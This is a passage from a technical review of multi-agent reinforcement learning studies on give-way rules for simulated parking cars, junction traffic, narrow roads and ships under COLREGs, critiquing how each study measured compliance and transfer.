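The second finding was that the rule's effect leaked to untracked cars. When Tanner enforced the any-goal rule for tracked cars, the cars also gave up goals when an untracked car was closer and wanted the same space. They did this noticeably more than under the same-goal rule for tracked cars, even though they had no direct information about the untracked car. Adding that information under the any-goal rule did not reduce the effect. Tanner leaves the cause open, but conjectures that it is related to neither (L, A) nor (G, S) containing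 the other.

The cars also became more selfish, by Tanner's definition, as the penalty increased under the broadest scheme. This definition comes from an earlier set of runs without a give-way penalty, in which Tanner varied the charge for changing goals from 0 to −0.3. The software recorded:

- the share of steps that a car spent exploring
- how often it moved towards its declared goal, or towards the space it was tracking while exploring
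- how many goals it dropped per attempt
- how many it lost, either because another car took the space or because it stopped tracking the space.

As the charge increased, cars explored more and drove more often towards spaces they had not declared. Tanner calls this selfish because such a car pursues a goal without telling the others. The paper gives about −0.8 as the charge at which the change began, but this is outside the range tested and must be a misprint. The cars also lost fewer goals, which Tanner takes as a sign that they waited to declare a space until they were confident of getting it.

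Tanner saw the same pattern as the give-way penalty increased, and concludes that collaboration did not arise in these models without selfishness.

### The missing baseline

Conformity measures how often a car drops its goal when another car is closer, but not how often it does so when no other car is closer. A car that dropped its goal on 30% of steps, regardless of the other cars, would score 30% in every context. It would appear to give way equally to tracked and untracked cars while responding to neither. Tanner reports no comparison that would rule this out.

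Suppose a car holds a goal for 1,000 steps, and another car is closer to the space on 300 of them. If it drops its goal on 90 of those 300 steps, its conformity to the broadest context is 30%. If it also drops its goal on 210 of the other 700 steps, its rate is 30% whether or not another car is closer. If it instead drops its goal on only 7 of those 700 steps, its rate without a closer car is 1%, and it has learned from the penalty to take other cars into account.

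Tanner's records may be enough to estimate this baseline. The software logged the total number of dropped goals, the share of time with a goal, and the counts for the broadest context. Subtracting that context's drops and steps from the totals would give an approximate rate of dropped goals when no other car was closer. Tanner's public code repository includes a results folder, but the saved summaries may not contain every count needed.

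The published results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which cars dropped goals at one fixed rate, because conformity would then be the same in every context, and under the broadest scheme it varied. But a car could also produce different rates without paying any attention to the others, for example by learning to drop goals that are far away. Suppose each of the six other cars has a 5% chance of being closer to the space when this car is near it, and a 30% chance when this car is far away. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one other car is closer is about 26% when this car is near and 88% when it is far away. A car that dropped only distant goals would therefore do so mostly when another car was closer.

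Conformity also depends on how long a car takes to give way. A car that drops its goal on the first step of a conflict scores 100% for that conflict, while one that waits until the tenth step scores 10%. The other car might get the space in both cases. A higher average could therefore mean that cars gave way in more conflicts or gave way sooner.

### Hiding a goal instead of giving way

A car can also avoid the penalty by hiding its goal. The penalty applies only if a car keeps a declared goal, so the car can drop the goal, continue towards the same space while exploring, and declare the goal again on arrival without penalty. Dropping the goal is still counted as giving way when conformity is measured.

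The default settings made this especially likely. Because each car tracked only one space, a car that gave way could not switch directly to another goal and had to start exploring. It continued to track the nearest free space, which would often be the one it had just given up. Tanner points out that a car could still find a new goal by exploring, but conformity does not show whether it did.

A car also loses little reward by hiding. While exploring, it loses 0.002 per step and forgoes the 0.00075 per step it would earn by approaching a declared goal. Over 20 steps that totals 0.055, or 0.105 if the car first has to drop its goal. A car that keeps a bad goal for the same 20 steps loses 4 at the largest penalty. If the goal stays bad throughout, the car loses less by hiding once the penalty exceeds about 0.005 per step, which is less than 3% of the maximum.

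Hiding its goal helps a car most when the closer car is not going to take the space. In a same-goal conflict, the closer car will probably arrive first, so a car that hides its goal gains little by continuing. Under an any-goal rule, however, the closer car may be heading elsewhere, in which case the car hiding its goal can take the space with little risk of losing it.

Exploring also gives a car an advantage over others under an any-goal rule. It has no declared goal, so it doesn't have to give way, but cars farther from a space must still give way to it. Under a same-goal rule they don't have to, because the exploring car hasn't declared that space as its goal. Tanner describes the rise in selfishness only for the broadest any-goal scheme, and doesn't say whether it also happened under the same-goal schemes, where hiding a goal should be less useful.

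If the cars were hiding their goals, that would explain why collaboration and selfishness appeared to be linked. When a car drops its goal but keeps driving towards the space, dropping the goal raises its conformity score and driving on counts as selfish, so the same manoeuvre raises both measures. Hiding could also explain why cars lost fewer goals, since a car that declares its goal just before it parks leaves little time for another car to take the space.

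"Selfish" may be too harsh a word for some of this behaviour. Suppose the closer car is passing a free space on its way to another. Under the any-goal rule, the car behind must give up the free space, although nobody else wants it. If that car hides its goal and parks there, it saves time without making anyone wait. Tanner recognises that giving way is not always necessary in any-goal contexts, for example when two cars are heading to different spaces and their paths do not cross.

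It is also possible that the cars were not hiding their goals. A car that has really given way must explore until it finds another space, and will sometimes drive towards the nearest free one as it does so. The study does not report how often a car would do this by chance, or how often it ended up in the space it had given up.

### Whether yielding leaked beyond the rule

Hiding and a general habit of dropping goals could both contribute to leaking, but a simpler possibility is that the enforced rule covered some of the situations Tanner counted as leaking.

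Suppose car A has declared a space 30 metres away. It is tracking car B, which is 25 metres from the space but looking for somewhere else to park. Car C, which A is not tracking, is 10 metres from the space and wants it. The any-goal rule for tracked cars penalises A for keeping its goal, because B is closer. Tanner's measure counts the situation under (G⁺, S), because the only closer car with the same goal is untracked. If A drops its goal, it has obeyed the rule because of B, but it appears to have yielded to C without enforcement.

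As the example shows, (G⁺, S) overlaps with the tracked context (L, A), although Tanner chose the G⁺ contexts because they were supposed to have no overlap with the tracked ones. There is no overlap when the condition on the closer car's goal is the same, so (G⁺, S) does not overlap with (L, S), and (G⁺, A) does not overlap with (L, A). The overlap between (G⁺, S) and (L, A) matters because leaking is conformity to (G⁺, S) while Tanner enforces (L, A).

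This overlap could produce a high score with no transfer beyond the rule. If a tracked car was also closer on 40% of the steps in (G⁺, S), and cars dropped their goals on half of those steps and on no others, conformity would be 20%. The study doesn't report the size of the overlap. It was probably not negligible with seven moving cars, although the nearest car was often stationary and so could not trigger the rule.

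The overlap would also explain the pattern of Tanner's results. Leaking should be greater under the any-goal rule than under the same-goal rule, because only the any-goal rule applies to some situations in (G⁺, S). Information about untracked cars should not remove the leaking, since a car in A's position would still have to give way to B. The written account reports leaking only into (G⁺, S) and leaves out whether yielding also leaked into (G⁺, A), the context where the enforced rule does not apply.

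Some yielding may still have spread to untracked cars. A car using the normal observations cannot respond directly to an untracked car, but it can respond to something that tends to occur at the same time, such as being far from its space. If the penalty makes a car drop distant goals, the effect will extend to untracked cars through resemblance, one of the mechanisms that theory predicts. This transfer beyond the rule would not show that the car had learned to consider other drivers.

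The extra yielding in same-goal conflicts under the any-goal rule concerns compliance where the rule applies, because that rule also covers every same-goal conflict with a closer tracked car, and the penalty is the same. It suggests that a designer might get more yielding in the most important conflicts by penalising a wider range of situations, provided that the cars are not just dropping or hiding their goals more often.

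### Whether the cars were better off

Tanner calls giving way a form of collaboration because it can save a car from chasing a space it will not get, and may reduce congestion. The software recorded parking, crashes, attempt lengths and rewards, but the study does not report parking rates, crash rates, parking times or total rewards for the give-way schemes. The results show compliance, at least as measured by conformity, but they do not show cooperation, because it is unclear whether giving way had either benefit in these runs.

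The parking rate could hardly improve, because in an earlier experiment seven cars that could choose their own spaces parked in 99.5% of attempts without a give-way rule. Any substantial benefit would have to come from shorter journeys or smoother traffic, and a penalty strong enough to make cars wander aimlessly could easily make both worse.

Penalties and restrictions also had side effects in other experiments in the study, where each car had a fixed space. When Tanner penalised cars for turning sharply at speed, they drove more slowly and smoothly but crashed more often, apparently because they were less able to swerve out of danger. In another experiment, Tanner treated every car as larger than it was during training. The cars learned to leave more room between them but parked less often.

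Tanner also does not report how many times the give-way runs or the runs on selfishness were repeated. Many of the other experiments have a stated number, usually three, and six for a comparison of what information cars share. Tanner notes that repetition is particularly useful when training often fails, and training did fail in several experiments, leaving cars that simply stopped. Without repeated runs, there is no way to tell how much of the difference between two schemes is due to chance.

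### A control that would decide the matter

The most useful addition would be a control group of cars penalised regardless of where the other cars are. An experimenter could record how often cars under the give-way rule are penalised, then penalise the control group at the same rate for holding any goal. Both groups would have the same overall reason to avoid declaring goals, but only the cars under the rule could learn that the penalty depends on other cars. If both groups had similar conformity scores, those scores would not be evidence of giving way.

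The experimenter would also need to follow each car after it dropped its goal. The possible explanations predict different behaviour:

| What the penalty taught the car | Drops its goal when no other car is closer | What it does after dropping its goal |
|---|---|---|
| To give way | Rarely | Leaves the space to the closer car and looks for another |
| To drop goals in general | About as often as when another car is closer | Varies, with no clear link to the closer car |
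| To hide its goal | Rarely, since it seldom declares a goal early | Often continues to the same space |

Comparing cars at similar distances from their spaces would show whether they were responding to other cars or only to the length of the journey. Letting each car track several spaces would also help, because it could switch directly to another space instead of exploring.

Transfer should be tested in (G⁺, A), where an untracked car is closer but no tracked car is. Tanner already ran a suitable scheme, which enforced the any-goal rule for tracked cars and gave every car information about untracked ones. These cars could tell when an untracked car was closer, but were never penalised in (G⁺, A). Yielding would have spread beyond the rule if they dropped their goals there more often than when no other car was closer, and more often than cars penalised at random times. It would also be cooperation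 if they then left the space to the closer car and the group parked sooner on average. Each comparison would need several independent training runs.

Even this would not show whether the cars would give way to others that had learned differently, since all seven trained under the same penalty and ran the same policy. It also would not show whether they would keep giving way if they went on learning after the penalty ended, because Tanner switched off learning for the measurements.

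### Later parking research

Two later studies have trained cars to yield while parking, but they test whether a car can park when priority is already settled, and neither has a group of cars learning under a penalty for failing to yield. In *SEG-Parking* (2025), a single learning car either parks alone or meets another car that has lower or higher priority. *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (2026) describes a test in which a car waits for one with priority to clear the aisle and finishes parking after 22.4 seconds. In a separate example with no other car, parking in the neighbouring space took 12.9 seconds.

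Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoPark*, cite Tanner's work and also train groups of cars that share one policy. They assign each car its own space, so cars do not compete for spaces and cannot give way by changing their goals. Cars receive no specific reward for yielding, but each is penalised for closing in on others, more heavily at higher closing speeds and shorter distances. The cars learned to pause halfway into a space or back out of an aisle to let another car pass. Yielding here is a physical movement, so a car cannot fake it by withdrawing a declaration. But the penalty does not depend on which car has priority, so the results do not show the effect of a give-way rule.

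Wei and colleagues also tested their cars with unfamiliar partners, in parking scenes recorded from real traffic. When the other cars slowed down in response to the learning car, it parked successfully in an average of 84.7% of attempts on one set of scenes and 75.8% on the other, over five training runs. When the others followed their recorded routes regardless, these averages fell to 79.7% and 69.8%. The cars therefore coped fairly well with partners that never made room for them, although they had trained only with copies of themselves.

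## Right-of-way rules at simulated junctions

In the parking experiment, cars gave way only when a penalty made them, and a car that held on to a space out of turn risked little more than a wasted journey. At a junction, a car that fails to yield can crash, so it already has a reason to let another car through, and a right-of-way rule determines which one. In *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars under such a rule and measured separately whether the cars crossed safely and whether they crossed in the right order.

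### How the cars learned whom to let through

The study used three junctions: an easy one with three entry lanes, a medium one with four, and a hard one with eight, two on each road. At most one car at a time starts from each lane. Each car has a random route and a stop sign, a yield sign or no sign. If two cars have different signs, priority depends on the signs. If they have the same sign or no sign, the car coming from the right goes first.

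Every tenth of a second, a neural network sets each car's acceleration and steering. All the cars train one shared network, but each earns its own reward. The network receives four simple images of the 50-by-50-metre area around the car, showing the road, the car's route, its sign and the other vehicles. The simulator works out who has priority and paints each other vehicle black if the car being controlled must let it through and white if not. The network therefore only has to learn how to behave towards black vehicles, and doesn't need to learn what "from the right" means.

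The rewards for acceleration depend mainly on how an attempt ends:

| How the attempt ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car reaches its exit | 1 |
| It crashes into a car that has priority over it | −1 |
| It crashes into any other car | −0.5 |
| It runs out of time | −1 |

The rule affects these rewards only through the crash penalty, so a car that cuts in front of a black car without crashing loses nothing. Suppose waiting lowers a car's expected reward by d, going carries a crash risk of r, and a crash carries a penalty of c. Going then earns 1 − r(1 + c) on average and waiting earns 1 − d, so going is better when r is below d/(1 + c). That limit is d/2 for a car without priority and d/1.5 for a car with it. Priority therefore raises the limit by one third, which is a fairly weak incentive.

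A mild incentive may be enough to get cars to follow a give-way rule. The black and white paint works like the chance event in Aumann's correlated equilibrium, since it signals to both cars in a conflict which one should go. Cars with equal crash penalties might have learned to follow the paint anyway, or learned the reverse convention, in which white cars give way to black ones. The study had no group with equal penalties, so it can't show how much the difference between −1 and −0.5 contributed.

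Obeying also reduced a car's reward very little. Cars earned up to 0.005 per step for driving near their target speed, but because this reward was proportional to speed, its total depended on the distance covered. A car that waited ten seconds and then finished collected as much as one that drove straight through, apart from the discount on later rewards. The main danger in waiting was running out of time, which carried the same penalty as the worst crash.

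### Safe crossings and correct crossings

After training, nearly all cars reached their exits, and those with signs drove more slowly:

| | No sign | Yield sign | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached exit, easy junction | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Reached exit, medium junction | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Reached exit, hard junction | 99.7% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Average speed, easy junction | 8.5 m/s | 8.3 m/s | 8.1 m/s |
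| Average speed, medium junction | 8.4 m/s | 7.9 m/s | 7.4 m/s |
| Average speed, hard junction | 8.2 m/s | 7.4 m/s | 5.9 m/s |

The paper prints success rates as fractions under percent signs, so its 0.998 means 99.8%. Each figure is an average over several traffic levels, with 3,000 attempts at each. A stop sign cut average speed by 5% at the easy junction and by 29% at the hard one. Cars ran out of time only at the hard junction's stop signs, where 1.6% of attempts timed out and 1.2% ended in a crash.

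The cars clearly took account of their signs, but these results don't show that they followed the rule. If a car with a stop sign pulls out in front of a car with priority, and the car with priority brakes, both reach their exits and both are counted as successes in the table. The number of successes would be the same if every pair of cars crossed in the wrong order.

Capasso and colleagues also tested whether the cars crossed in order of priority. All the cars in an episode started together at the same speed, so they reached the junction at nearly the same moment. If any car crossed before one with higher priority, the whole episode counted as an infraction. Across 9,000 episodes at each junction, the cars completed 98.5% without an infraction at the easy junction, 99.0% at the medium one and 86.3% at the hard one.

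The researchers suggest that the hard junction's larger spaces led cars to take more risks, but the number of cars may matter more. Three cars form 3 pairs, while eight form 28. If each pair independently had a 0.5% chance of crossing in the wrong order, infractions would occur in 1.5% of episodes with three cars and 13% with eight, close to the observed 1.5% and 13.7%. The estimate is rough, since many pairs never cross paths, and it predicts 3% for the medium junction, where the observed rate was 1%. Still, cars at the hard junction may have followed the rules about as reliably in each encounter as cars at the easy one.

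Two cars that ignored priority would cross in the wrong order about half the time, so these results show good compliance. Any benefit to the group is harder to judge, because no cars trained without the rule drove at the same junctions for comparison.

### What too much waiting costs

Capasso and colleagues compared their learned policy with a fixed rule under which the car always stops at the line. The car then calculates how long each approaching car would take to reach its path at constant speed, and sets off only if the shortest of these times exceeds a threshold. It sometimes came close to never leaving the line, which would still comply with the stop sign. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best results without any crashes.

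Both drivers succeeded in more than 99% of attempts when the junction held at most four or eight other cars. With up to twelve, the fixed-rule car often ran out of time, and the difference between the two drivers' results grew as cars arrived more frequently. The fixed rule assumes that nobody will slow down, so in dense traffic it rejects gaps that a driver who could read the other cars' movements would take.

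Some of the time saved may not have been a gain. The fixed rule had to avoid every crash, whereas the learned cars crashed in 1.2% of their ordinary attempts from stop signs at the same junction. The comparison also did not count infractions, so a learned car that pushed in and made others brake would have scored as a success, even though it had passed its delay on to them.

*On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning* (Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues, 2020) compares cars trained with penalties for breaking traffic rules with cars trained without them, which makes it easier to see how much speed cars give up by driving cautiously. The rules did not assign priority. They penalised driving at more than a fifth of top speed in or near a junction, following too closely, and leaving the right-hand lane when it was clear. At every step, a car in the penalised group earned its speed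 as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for each rule it was breaking. A car crossing a junction at top speed therefore earned 1 − 1 = 0, while slowing to a fifth of that speed earned 0.2. Cars trained without penalties still lost time whenever they crashed.

Over 20 training runs with 40 cars, the penalised group crashed less, drove more slowly, and differed less in speed from car to car. The researchers then varied the traffic from 10 cars to 80. Collisions kept rising among the cars without rules and stayed much lower among those with rules. However, the rules also caused congestion, so beyond a certain density, extra cars no longer increased the total distance that the group drove.

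Talamini and colleagues point out that the cars stayed safer after training, without rewards or penalties. Their policy had stopped changing by then, so we can't tell from this whether cars that continued to learn would have kept to the rules.

Cars that cross a junction faster can also collide less often. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) compares three ways of training cars to cross a junction without lights. Cars trained by the new method took 7.8 simulation steps on average and never collided during evaluation. Those trained by the other two methods took 12.7 and 13.2 steps and had 35 and 31 collisions, respectively. The paper attributes the faster crossings to less unnecessary yielding, because the cars planned ahead instead of reacting to conflicts at the last moment.

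Designers have tried to build a limit on waiting into the priority rule. In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), priority between conflicting directions depends on a weighted measure of queue length and waiting time, and a vehicle's reward falls by 1 if a conflict occurs in the junction. A direction's priority rises while its cars wait, which should prevent the endless waits that priority to the right allows. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) uses separate reward components for delay and yielding, so that a car does not lose out by waiting when it has to. A shared component for how well traffic clears the junction also gives each car an interest in the others' progress.

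A reward can also focus too narrowly on the rule. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car rewarded for how well it satisfied formal traffic rules, with a separate training phase for each rule. At first the car got no reward for arriving, so it learned lower values for states near the destination than for states further away, where more steps remained to collect rewards. The designers had to add a reward for progress along the route.

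### Right of way without a rule

Pal and colleagues, whose cars learned several driving conventions without being told to, also checked whether the cars followed right of way. Under their definition, whichever of two cars arrives at a junction first should leave first. (The printed definition names the wrong car as the offender, but this does not affect which pairs count as violations.) On a junction from a real road map, the trained cars followed this rule 85.25% of the time (± 8.9 points), and the rate rose during training.

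Each car followed a fixed path and controlled only its acceleration. It gained 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with smaller deductions for jerky driving and for the distance still to go. The rewards included no term for the order in which cars crossed, and when two cars collided, both lost the same amount regardless of fault.

The figure is close to the 86.3% that Capasso and colleagues found at their hard junction, but the two are hardly comparable. It concerns pairs of cars and their order of arrival, whereas the 86.3% concerns whole episodes, which could fail because of a single mistake among eight cars. The order in those episodes was set by signs and by which car was on the right.

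It is also unclear how much of the 85% reflects yielding. Two cars that drive straight through at the same speed will normally leave in the order they arrived, even if neither gives way, and a car behind another on the same path can hardly leave first. But the junction had traffic signals, and a car that arrives first at a red light should leave after one that arrives later on green, so good driving would sometimes count as a violation. The rise during training suggests that the cars learned something about order, but measuring how much would require a comparison with cars that ignored one another.

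Pal and colleagues explain the result by efficiency, arguing that serving cars in order of arrival minimises average waiting time when every car takes about as long to cross. It does, but so does any other order that never leaves the junction idle. If three waiting cars each need four seconds to cross, the waits are 0, 4 and 8 seconds whichever goes first. Efficiency therefore explains why the cars would learn some order, but not why they would learn order of arrival. A simpler reason may be that the first car to arrive is already in the way of the others.

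The training objective may explain why these cars gave way without a penalty when Tanner's parking cars did not. Pal and colleagues set out to maximise the sum of all the cars' rewards, while Tanner's cars each pursued their own. A car that delays three others by two seconds each to save itself one second lowers the sum, so training should discourage this even if nobody crashes. Sharing a policy can't be the whole explanation, because Tanner's cars shared one as well.

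Another difference between the situations could produce the same result even if the cars were selfish. A car that refuses to yield at a junction may crash, whereas a car that refuses to give up a parking space usually just arrives second. The risk of a crash was apparently enough to make the cars that Sisask and colleagues trained yield, even though they got no reward for yielding at stop lines. Hiding the stop line made a difference in only one encounter, where the car behind the line failed to give way when it was visible but gave way when it was hidden.

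### Narrow roads where nobody has priority

A narrow passage between parked cars is the standard example of a situation that right-of-way rules often do not settle. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, trained cars on a longer version, a residential road with parked cars on both sides and occasional gaps to pull into. Two cars approach from opposite ends, neither has priority, and they cannot communicate. Every 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, each car decides whether to drive on, pull over or stop where it is.

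Instead of a rule, the researchers gave each car a level of cooperativeness, c, between 0 and 0.5. When the cars are less than 80 metres apart, each earns

[(1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed] / 10

at every step. Suppose one car waits while the other passes at 8 m/s. With c at 0.1, the waiting car earns 0.08 per step and would earn 0.72 if their places were reversed. With c at 0.5, it earns 0.4 either way and has no reason to mind who goes first. Both cars also gain 8 for getting through and lose at least 3 for crashing, or 3 for running out of time. A car can observe its own c but not the other's.

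The trained cars got through in 99.1% of attempts on average. The researchers also wrote two fixed policies for comparison. One pulled over whenever the oncoming car came within 90 metres and there was room, and it succeeded in 89.1% of attempts. The other predicted where the cars could meet and succeeded in 96.4%. Both failed mainly when the two cars faced mirror-image choices and each did the same thing. The trained cars could break such ties, probably by reacting to small details of each other's movements.

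A priority rule would also break the tie, and more simply. But since cars with learned policies already succeeded in 99.1% of attempts, a rule could prevent few additional failures on this road. It might still save time. Cars with a higher c took longer to get through, even though their success depended less on forcing the other car aside. One of the best policies succeeded in 99.5% of attempts with c at 0.3, whatever the other car's level.

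Killing and colleagues drew each car's c at random during training, so even cars that cared only about their own speed had trained with more considerate ones. The results don't show that a wholly selfish population would do as well. The cars could handle unfamiliar partners. When cars from separate training runs met, they succeeded in 99.05% of attempts, compared with 99.09% for cars that met copies of themselves, and extreme combinations of c caused less trouble.

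How selfish can a population be before it stops learning to yield? Sugawara (2011), in *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games*, tried five types of agent in a simpler narrow-road game. Twenty cars drove each way around a ring with four narrow parts. At a narrow part, each car chose to proceed or stay, and the pair played again if neither got through. Every type lost 5 if both cars proceeded and gained 3 for proceeding alone. They differed in what they got for staying:

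| Type of agent | Stays while the other proceeds | Stays while the other stays | Journeys became faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 3 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Normal | −0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Selfish | −0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Self-centred | −5 | −0.5 | No |

All the cars in a society were of the same type, and the results are averages over 1,000 trials. The selfish cars learned a stable norm although they gained nothing from another car's progress. When the other car was going to proceed, a selfish car lost 0.5 by staying and 5 by proceeding. A self-centred car lost 5 either way, so it had nothing to gain by yielding. Whether yielding developed depended on how large the penalty for losing a turn was compared with the penalty for being stuck. Only the most extreme type had a turn penalty high enough to prevent it.

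Norms that develop in this way can remain local. In *Emergence of Norms in Interactions with Complex Rewards*, Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) modelled cars turning left at a T-junction in front of traffic on the main road. The cars belonged to communities of 1,000, some more assertive than others, and used Q-learning to choose whether to go or yield. No one punished a car that departed from the local norm. Two communities were more likely to develop the same norm when they had more contact and when a wider range of behaviour suited both. Without enough of either, a car visiting the other community could misjudge what drivers there would do.

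### New junctions and new conventions

Capasso and colleagues base their strongest claim of transfer on recorded traffic. The inD dataset contains about ten hours of traffic filmed by drone at four German junctions. The researchers rebuilt the junctions in their simulator, replayed 7,386 cars, trucks and buses along their recorded paths, and added one learned car at a time. The learned cars had never trained on any of these junctions or encountered human traffic. They succeeded in more than 99% of 2,702 attempts. None ran out of time or left its path, so at most 27 attempts ended in a crash.

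This was a demanding test of collision avoidance because the recorded vehicles could not brake or swerve for a car that wasn't in the original traffic. It was a narrower test of the right-of-way rule because the learned car always had the lowest priority and started from the least busy lane, so it never had to decide whether it was its turn to go ahead of another vehicle. A car that yielded to everyone, regardless of priority, could have done just as well. Since no other vehicle could give way to the learned car, yielding was also almost the same as avoiding crashes.

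The test changed the junction and the other vehicles but kept the same rule, so it measured transfer under that rule. The simulator helped by marking priority with colour. At a new junction, it works out which vehicles to paint black, and the car only has to treat them as it did in training. Capasso and colleagues suggest that maps and sensors could supply this information in a real car, but then whoever wrote that software would do much of the work of applying the rule to a new place.

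Later junction studies have also mostly tested on layouts not used in training. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) trained a car at seven junctions without lights and tested it at three others. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a roadside controller that drove up to three cars at once. Its rewards included one term for yielding as traffic rules require and another for cooperation. After training at one simulated junction, the controller drove three cars through a model of a Tokyo campus junction with a failure rate of 0.02%, the same as at the original junction. No run left out the yielding term, so its effect is unknown. Because one controller drove all the cars, it also did not have to get separate agents to give way.

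Some recent work has changed a traffic convention between training and testing, though the convention was which side of the road to drive on, not who gives way. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on maps of American cities, where traffic keeps right, drove well on maps of Singapore, where it keeps left. It scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. The paper concludes that the cars had learned to follow whatever lanes they found. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a case with the opposite outcome, in which four cars moved from Singapore to Boston kept driving on the left. Two met head-on within four seconds, and none of the four reached its goal. After further training by the paper's method, all four kept right and reached their goals.

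Lane markings can show a car which side to drive on, so a policy that follows them may adapt without learning anything new. The layout of an unsigned junction doesn't show who has priority in the same way. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a change in yielding norms where the learner is a pedestrian. The pedestrian had few collisions when it was moved, without further training, into traffic with more cooperative drivers, but its behaviour changed markedly only after it continued training there. An agent can evidently be safe under a new norm while still acting on habits suited to the old one.

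None of these tests took cars that had learned to give way at junctions and put them where the rule did not settle who should go first. Capasso and colleagues excluded one such case by never giving every lane at a junction the same sign, which avoided the deadlock that priority to the right can cause. Yet people most often need that rule at crossroads with no signs. If four trained cars arrived at one together and had learned only to wait for black cars, they would all wait until time ran out.

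In a narrow passage, neither car has priority, but the simulator must paint each one a colour. If each sees the other as white, both may go, and if each sees the other as black, both may wait. Painting one car white and the other black would solve the problem, but it would extend the rule to the passage. Testing transfer beyond the rule would therefore need cars that work out priority from what they observe, without paint. An experimenter could train one group at junctions with Capasso and colleagues' unequal crash penalties and another with equal ones, then compare how the two groups share the passage.

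## Give-way rules for ships, as penalties and as hard limits

Capasso and colleagues' simulator marked the other vehicles to show who had priority, so the cars they trained did not have to work it out. At sea, priority between two ships depends mainly on their positions and headings, so a learning ship can work it out from what it observes. Researchers have used both penalties and filters to impose the rules of the sea on simulated ships, and one study compares the two methods in the same encounters.

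### Who gives way at sea

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as the COLREGs, date from 1972. For two ships under engine power on a collision course, they define three kinds of encounter:

| Encounter | Who must keep clear | How |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both ships | Each turns right, so that they pass left side to left side |
| Crossing | The ship that has the other on its right | It avoids passing in front of the other if it can |
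| Overtaking | The ship coming up from behind | It may pass on either side |

A give-way vessel is a ship that must keep clear of another. When two ships cross or one overtakes the other, the other ship is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. The crossing rule gives priority to the ship on the right, as the same rule does on roads. The head-on rule gives neither ship priority and is more like a convention about which side of the road to use.

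The regulations also require the give-way vessel to act early and substantially, and any change of course should be large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other ship. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that such a sharp turn often wastes energy, but it is meant to show the other crew what the ship is doing. The requirement for a large turn also makes yielding easier to measure at sea than on the road, since a researcher can check whether a ship turned by a given number of degrees.

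The stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course makes it predictable. It also removes the give-way vessel's temptation to push in, which arises among cars when the one with priority nearly always brakes. However, *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) explains that if the give-way vessel fails to act, the stand-on vessel has to make a last-minute manoeuvre to reduce the risk of collision. A give-way vessel could try to exploit this exception by sailing on, but it would be relying on the other ship to turn in time.

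### Penalties for getting too close

In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues trained a simulated model ship to follow a set path through traffic. They penalized the ship for being near other vessels, whether or not it had broken a rule. The size of the penalty depended on the other vessels' distance, which side they were on, and whether they were approaching. The researchers adjusted these penalties so that the ship would usually be penalized least if it followed the regulations when passing.

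In head-on encounters, the ship reliably turned right when the researchers varied the other vessel's angle of approach by up to 5° either way. In crossings, it passed behind the other vessel when it reasonably could, although Meyer and colleagues noted a "cut-off" at approach angles of more than 45°. The ship was much smaller than the other vessels, which the researchers treated as restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, so the regulations required it to give way to all of them. It therefore never had to learn when it was entitled to go first, and neither did the learned car that Capasso and colleagues put into recorded German traffic.

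The later study by Larsen and colleagues, which shares several authors, replaced these charges with an index of collision risk:

risk = max(0, 0.3 √(u_D u_T) + 0.2 u_θ + 0.3 u_R + 0.2 u_V)

u_D is high if the two ships will pass close together on their present courses, and u_T is high if they will do so soon. The other terms depend on the other ship's direction (u_θ), its current distance (u_R), and how much of its speed is directed toward the learned ship (u_V). At every step, the learned ship loses reward equal to 10 times the risk for each vessel within range.

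The right-hand rule enters this formula mainly through u_θ. If two otherwise identical vessels are 60° to the right and 60° to the left of the learned ship's bow, the study's settings give a u_θ of about 0.79 for the one on the right and 0.20 for the one on the left. The vessel on the right therefore adds about 1.2 more to the ship's penalty per step. The researchers added u_V after finding that the other terms did not do enough to deter the ship from crossing in front of others. u_V is negative when the other vessel is moving away, which reduces the penalty for passing behind.

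After training, the ship behaved correctly in all 100 head-on encounters, all 100 crossings from the right, and all 100 crossings from the left. Within each set, the other ship's direction varied by only about 5°. Even for such similar encounters, 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

The result for crossings from the left is also hard to interpret. The learned ship is the stand-on vessel in those encounters, but the study focused on the rules for head-on encounters, crossings and give-way vessels, and did not include the duty to stand on. The penalty discourages closeness on both sides, so a ship that turned away from a vessel on its left could have counted as a success.

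Larsen and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the ship would behave as well in more complex situations. They did test it in simulations of the Trondheim Fjord with recorded traffic, where it merged with two-way traffic and found its way among small islands. They show the routes it took but do not report how often it complied with the regulations. They did not expect it always to comply, because the regulations do not clearly define the right action in many such situations.

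### A filter built from the regulations

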